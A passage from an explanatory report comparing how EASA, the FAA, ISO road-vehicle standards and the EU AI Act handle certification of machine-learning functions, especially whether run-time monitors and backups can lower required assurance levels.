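EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02, 2024) sets its main limit between major and hazardous failures. For now, EASA accepts functions trained on labelled examples only if the learned part contains nothing at assurance level A or B. For training on unlabelled data, it accepts only level D. The main limit is at the point where the test times in the table become impractical, but EASA instead cites little service experience and the lack of an accepted way to meet some of its hardest objectives.

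EASA also doesn't let engineers use independence between parts to lower the assurance level of items within the learned part. In a conventional design, engineers can develop one part less rigorously if an independent part would also have to fail before harm occurred. Under SAE's ARP4754 guidelines for aircraft systems, for example, one part of a function whose failure would be catastrophic can stay at level A while another drops to level C. Bezzecchi and colleagues take EASA's rule to mean that the learned part needs the full rigour of its assigned level even within a larger system. On that reading, adding a monitor can't bring a level A learned controller down to a level that EASA accepts.

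EASA expects that developers will sometimes be unable to explain a model fully or complete the learning assurance. To reduce the remaining risk, it suggests monitoring the output in real time, disabling the learned system when necessary and recovering through a traditional backup. Users may also get a switch to turn the function off, so that wrong outputs don't distract them. The monitor and backup must themselves go through the safety assessment, and may have to be independent of the learned part. EASA thus treats a monitor as protection against unknown errors, but not as a reason to develop the model less carefully.

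EASA also classifies functions by authority. At Level 1 the system assists a person, at Level 2 it can act under a person's oversight, and at Level 3 it acts with little or no supervision. A function with more authority is more likely to need a monitor, but the restriction on levels A and B still applies when authority is limited. Limiting authority helps mainly by making the worst effect of an error less severe, which can lower the required assurance level.

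Another EASA objective is for the system to diagnose its own failures and tell the user what went wrong and why. An ordinary self-test can do this for a failed camera, but when an intact neural network produces a wrong output, the user learns of it only if a monitor detects the error.

Issue 02 is guidance, not law, although EASA can apply it to individual certification projects. On 3 June 2026 EASA published a successor, Proposed Issue 03, and invited comments until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), the proposal adds Level 3 functions and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. EASA still described it as proposed in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September.

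EASA is developing binding rules separately. In November 2025 it published a rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, which AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025) describes as its first on AI, with a three-month consultation. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the proposal introduces new requirements that don't depend on the type of technology, instead of adapting existing regulations. The terms of reference for the wider project state that EASA plans to amend all related certification specifications.

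### The FAA's project-by-project approach

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of a general framework. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins Aerospace, describe a Collins project in which a small neural network replaces a slow calculation that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilots. Collins gave the FAA details of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

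The pilots decide whether to follow the recommendation, so the function is only level D. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial. The agreement is therefore good evidence that a learned function can pass through the existing process, but weak evidence that one that moves a control surface could do the same.

Unlike EASA's roadmap, the FAA's has no fixed ceiling. It recommends starting with functions whose failure would have only minor effects and working upwards with experience. The FAA also considers the type of aircraft. For a small drone, it thinks level D may be appropriate even for a system that could cause a loss of control. In 2024 it considered common international methods for highly critical learned functions possible within three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

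The FAA neither grants nor rules out credit for monitors. It lists run-time assurance as a research topic and wants answers to three questions:

- Did the engineers design the model that evaluates the main function's output correctly?
- If the backup can guarantee safe performance, why is it not the primary system?
- How confident can anyone be in that guarantee?

Designers can often answer the second question by saying that the backup is safe but does the job badly. An aircraft that brakes whenever its position is uncertain stays on the taxiway but may never reach the runway. The question is harder to answer for a network that avoids other aircraft, because a conventional planner can do the same job. The network then needs some other benefit, such as using less memory, that outweighs the extra uncertainty.

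The two regulators also describe the relationship between people and learned functions differently. EASA calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming". The FAA avoids human terms because they make it unclear who is responsible and suggest that the system will fail as a person would. In its view, AI can perform autopilot functions but can't be a copilot. The accidents described earlier support this caution. The pilots of the first 737 MAX aircraft needed to know exactly what MCAS would do with a false reading, and they could not have learned this by thinking of it as a colleague.

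### Industry standards for aircraft and cars

An industry standard could give both regulators a common method. SAE's G-34 committee and its European counterpart, EUROCAE's WG-114, have been writing one jointly under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. The FAA's 2024 timetable gave no completion date for it. Meanwhile, companies have had to agree with regulators on the evidence for each project.

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, in 2024. It supplements existing standards such as ISO 26262, which gives each safety requirement an integrity level from A to D. D is the strictest level, whereas in aviation A is the strictest.

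ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a level D requirement between independent parts, and one part may have no integrity level if the other meets level D by itself. In principle, a carmaker could therefore develop a learned driving function under ordinary quality management and rely on a conventional monitor to meet the safety requirement. The monitor must then be able to prevent the harm on its own. It could plausibly prevent a collision with a solid object ahead, but it is much less likely to be able to choose a safe response to an unusual collision. EASA doesn't allow a comparable reduction for learned parts in aircraft.

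### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act covers both redundancy and switching off. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so redundancy is optional. The article doesn't specify what the redundant part must protect against, even though a second copy of a model would repeat the first copy's errors.

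Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such systems. Where appropriate and proportionate, they must be able to override an output or bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". This works for a machine that can stop safely at any time, but not for an aircraft in flight or a robotaxi on Wuhan's ring road. The qualification "appropriate and proportionate" allows for functions that have to keep working.

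An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act itself lists, such as safety components of electricity networks, and the later one to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws.

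Articles 14 and 15 will not apply directly to most aircraft and cars on either date. These products already need approval under detailed sector laws, and under a second set of rules, two authorities could judge the same autopilot differently. The Act therefore requires EU lawmakers to take its high-risk requirements into account when they write rules under the sector laws. For aviation, Article 108 adds this obligation to the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. For cars, Articles 107 and 109 add it to the approval laws, which work alongside the UN regulations on automated driving.

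### Should a monitor lower the assurance level?

The argument for giving credit to monitors starts from conventional practice. Suppose a learned controller gives a dangerous command once in 100,000 hours, and an independent monitor misses one in 10,000 of them. Together they let a dangerous command through once in a billion hours. Engineers could feasibly test the controller for 300,000 hours and develop the monitor as conventional level A software. If the monitor gets no credit, they have to bring the controller itself to level A, just as they would without a monitor, and no accepted method exists for doing that.

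The objection is that nobody has shown how many errors the monitor misses. Level A development can show that a monitor meets its requirements, but not that those requirements cover every dangerous error the network can make. To show by testing that the monitor misses no more than one dangerous error in 10,000, engineers would need to see it catch about 30,000 in a row. The controller in the example would take 3 billion hours to produce that many, which is as long as testing the whole system would take.

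A controller that made errors more often wouldn't shorten the testing. If it made a dangerous error every 1,000 hours, the monitor could miss no more than one in a million. To verify that rate, engineers would need 3 million errors, which would again take 3 billion hours. Testing the monitor therefore takes as long as testing the controller without one.

Engineers can collect errors faster by provoking them, as Cofer's team did when it deliberately trained a taxiing network badly. But a badly trained network's errors may be easier to detect than the rare errors of a good one, so a monitor that catches 30,000 errors from the bad network could still miss many from the good one.

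The objection is much weaker if engineers can prove what the monitor covers. They can do this for the braking monitor described earlier, whatever commands the network proposes. The proof depends on the measured distance, the condition of the brakes and the behaviour of other vehicles, and engineers can test the first two in conventional ways. They cannot prove coverage for monitors that check whether an image looks familiar, and the three runway monitors described earlier missed about half of the network's errors.

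Giving credit is therefore justified only for some monitors. EASA refuses it for all of them, which is too strict for the braking monitor. The refusal is easier to defend as a temporary rule, because regulators still have few service records for checking whether a monitor's assumptions hold. EASA plans to revisit the rule once there is more experience with learned functions.

EASA's view is that an AI tool aviation organisations use in their work may need no qualification if its users fully and independently verify its outputs. If they rely on unverified outputs in safety-related work, the tool needs qualification that matches the risk. Under a similar test for on-board functions, regulators would credit a monitor only for the dangers it can check completely.

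Even then, the credit would apply only to malfunctions, because a monitor can't compensate for a function that stops too often. If losing the function would be hazardous, as with steering in a driverless car, the fallback has to steer well enough to bring the car to a safe stop, and engineers have to develop it to the level required for a loss of steering.
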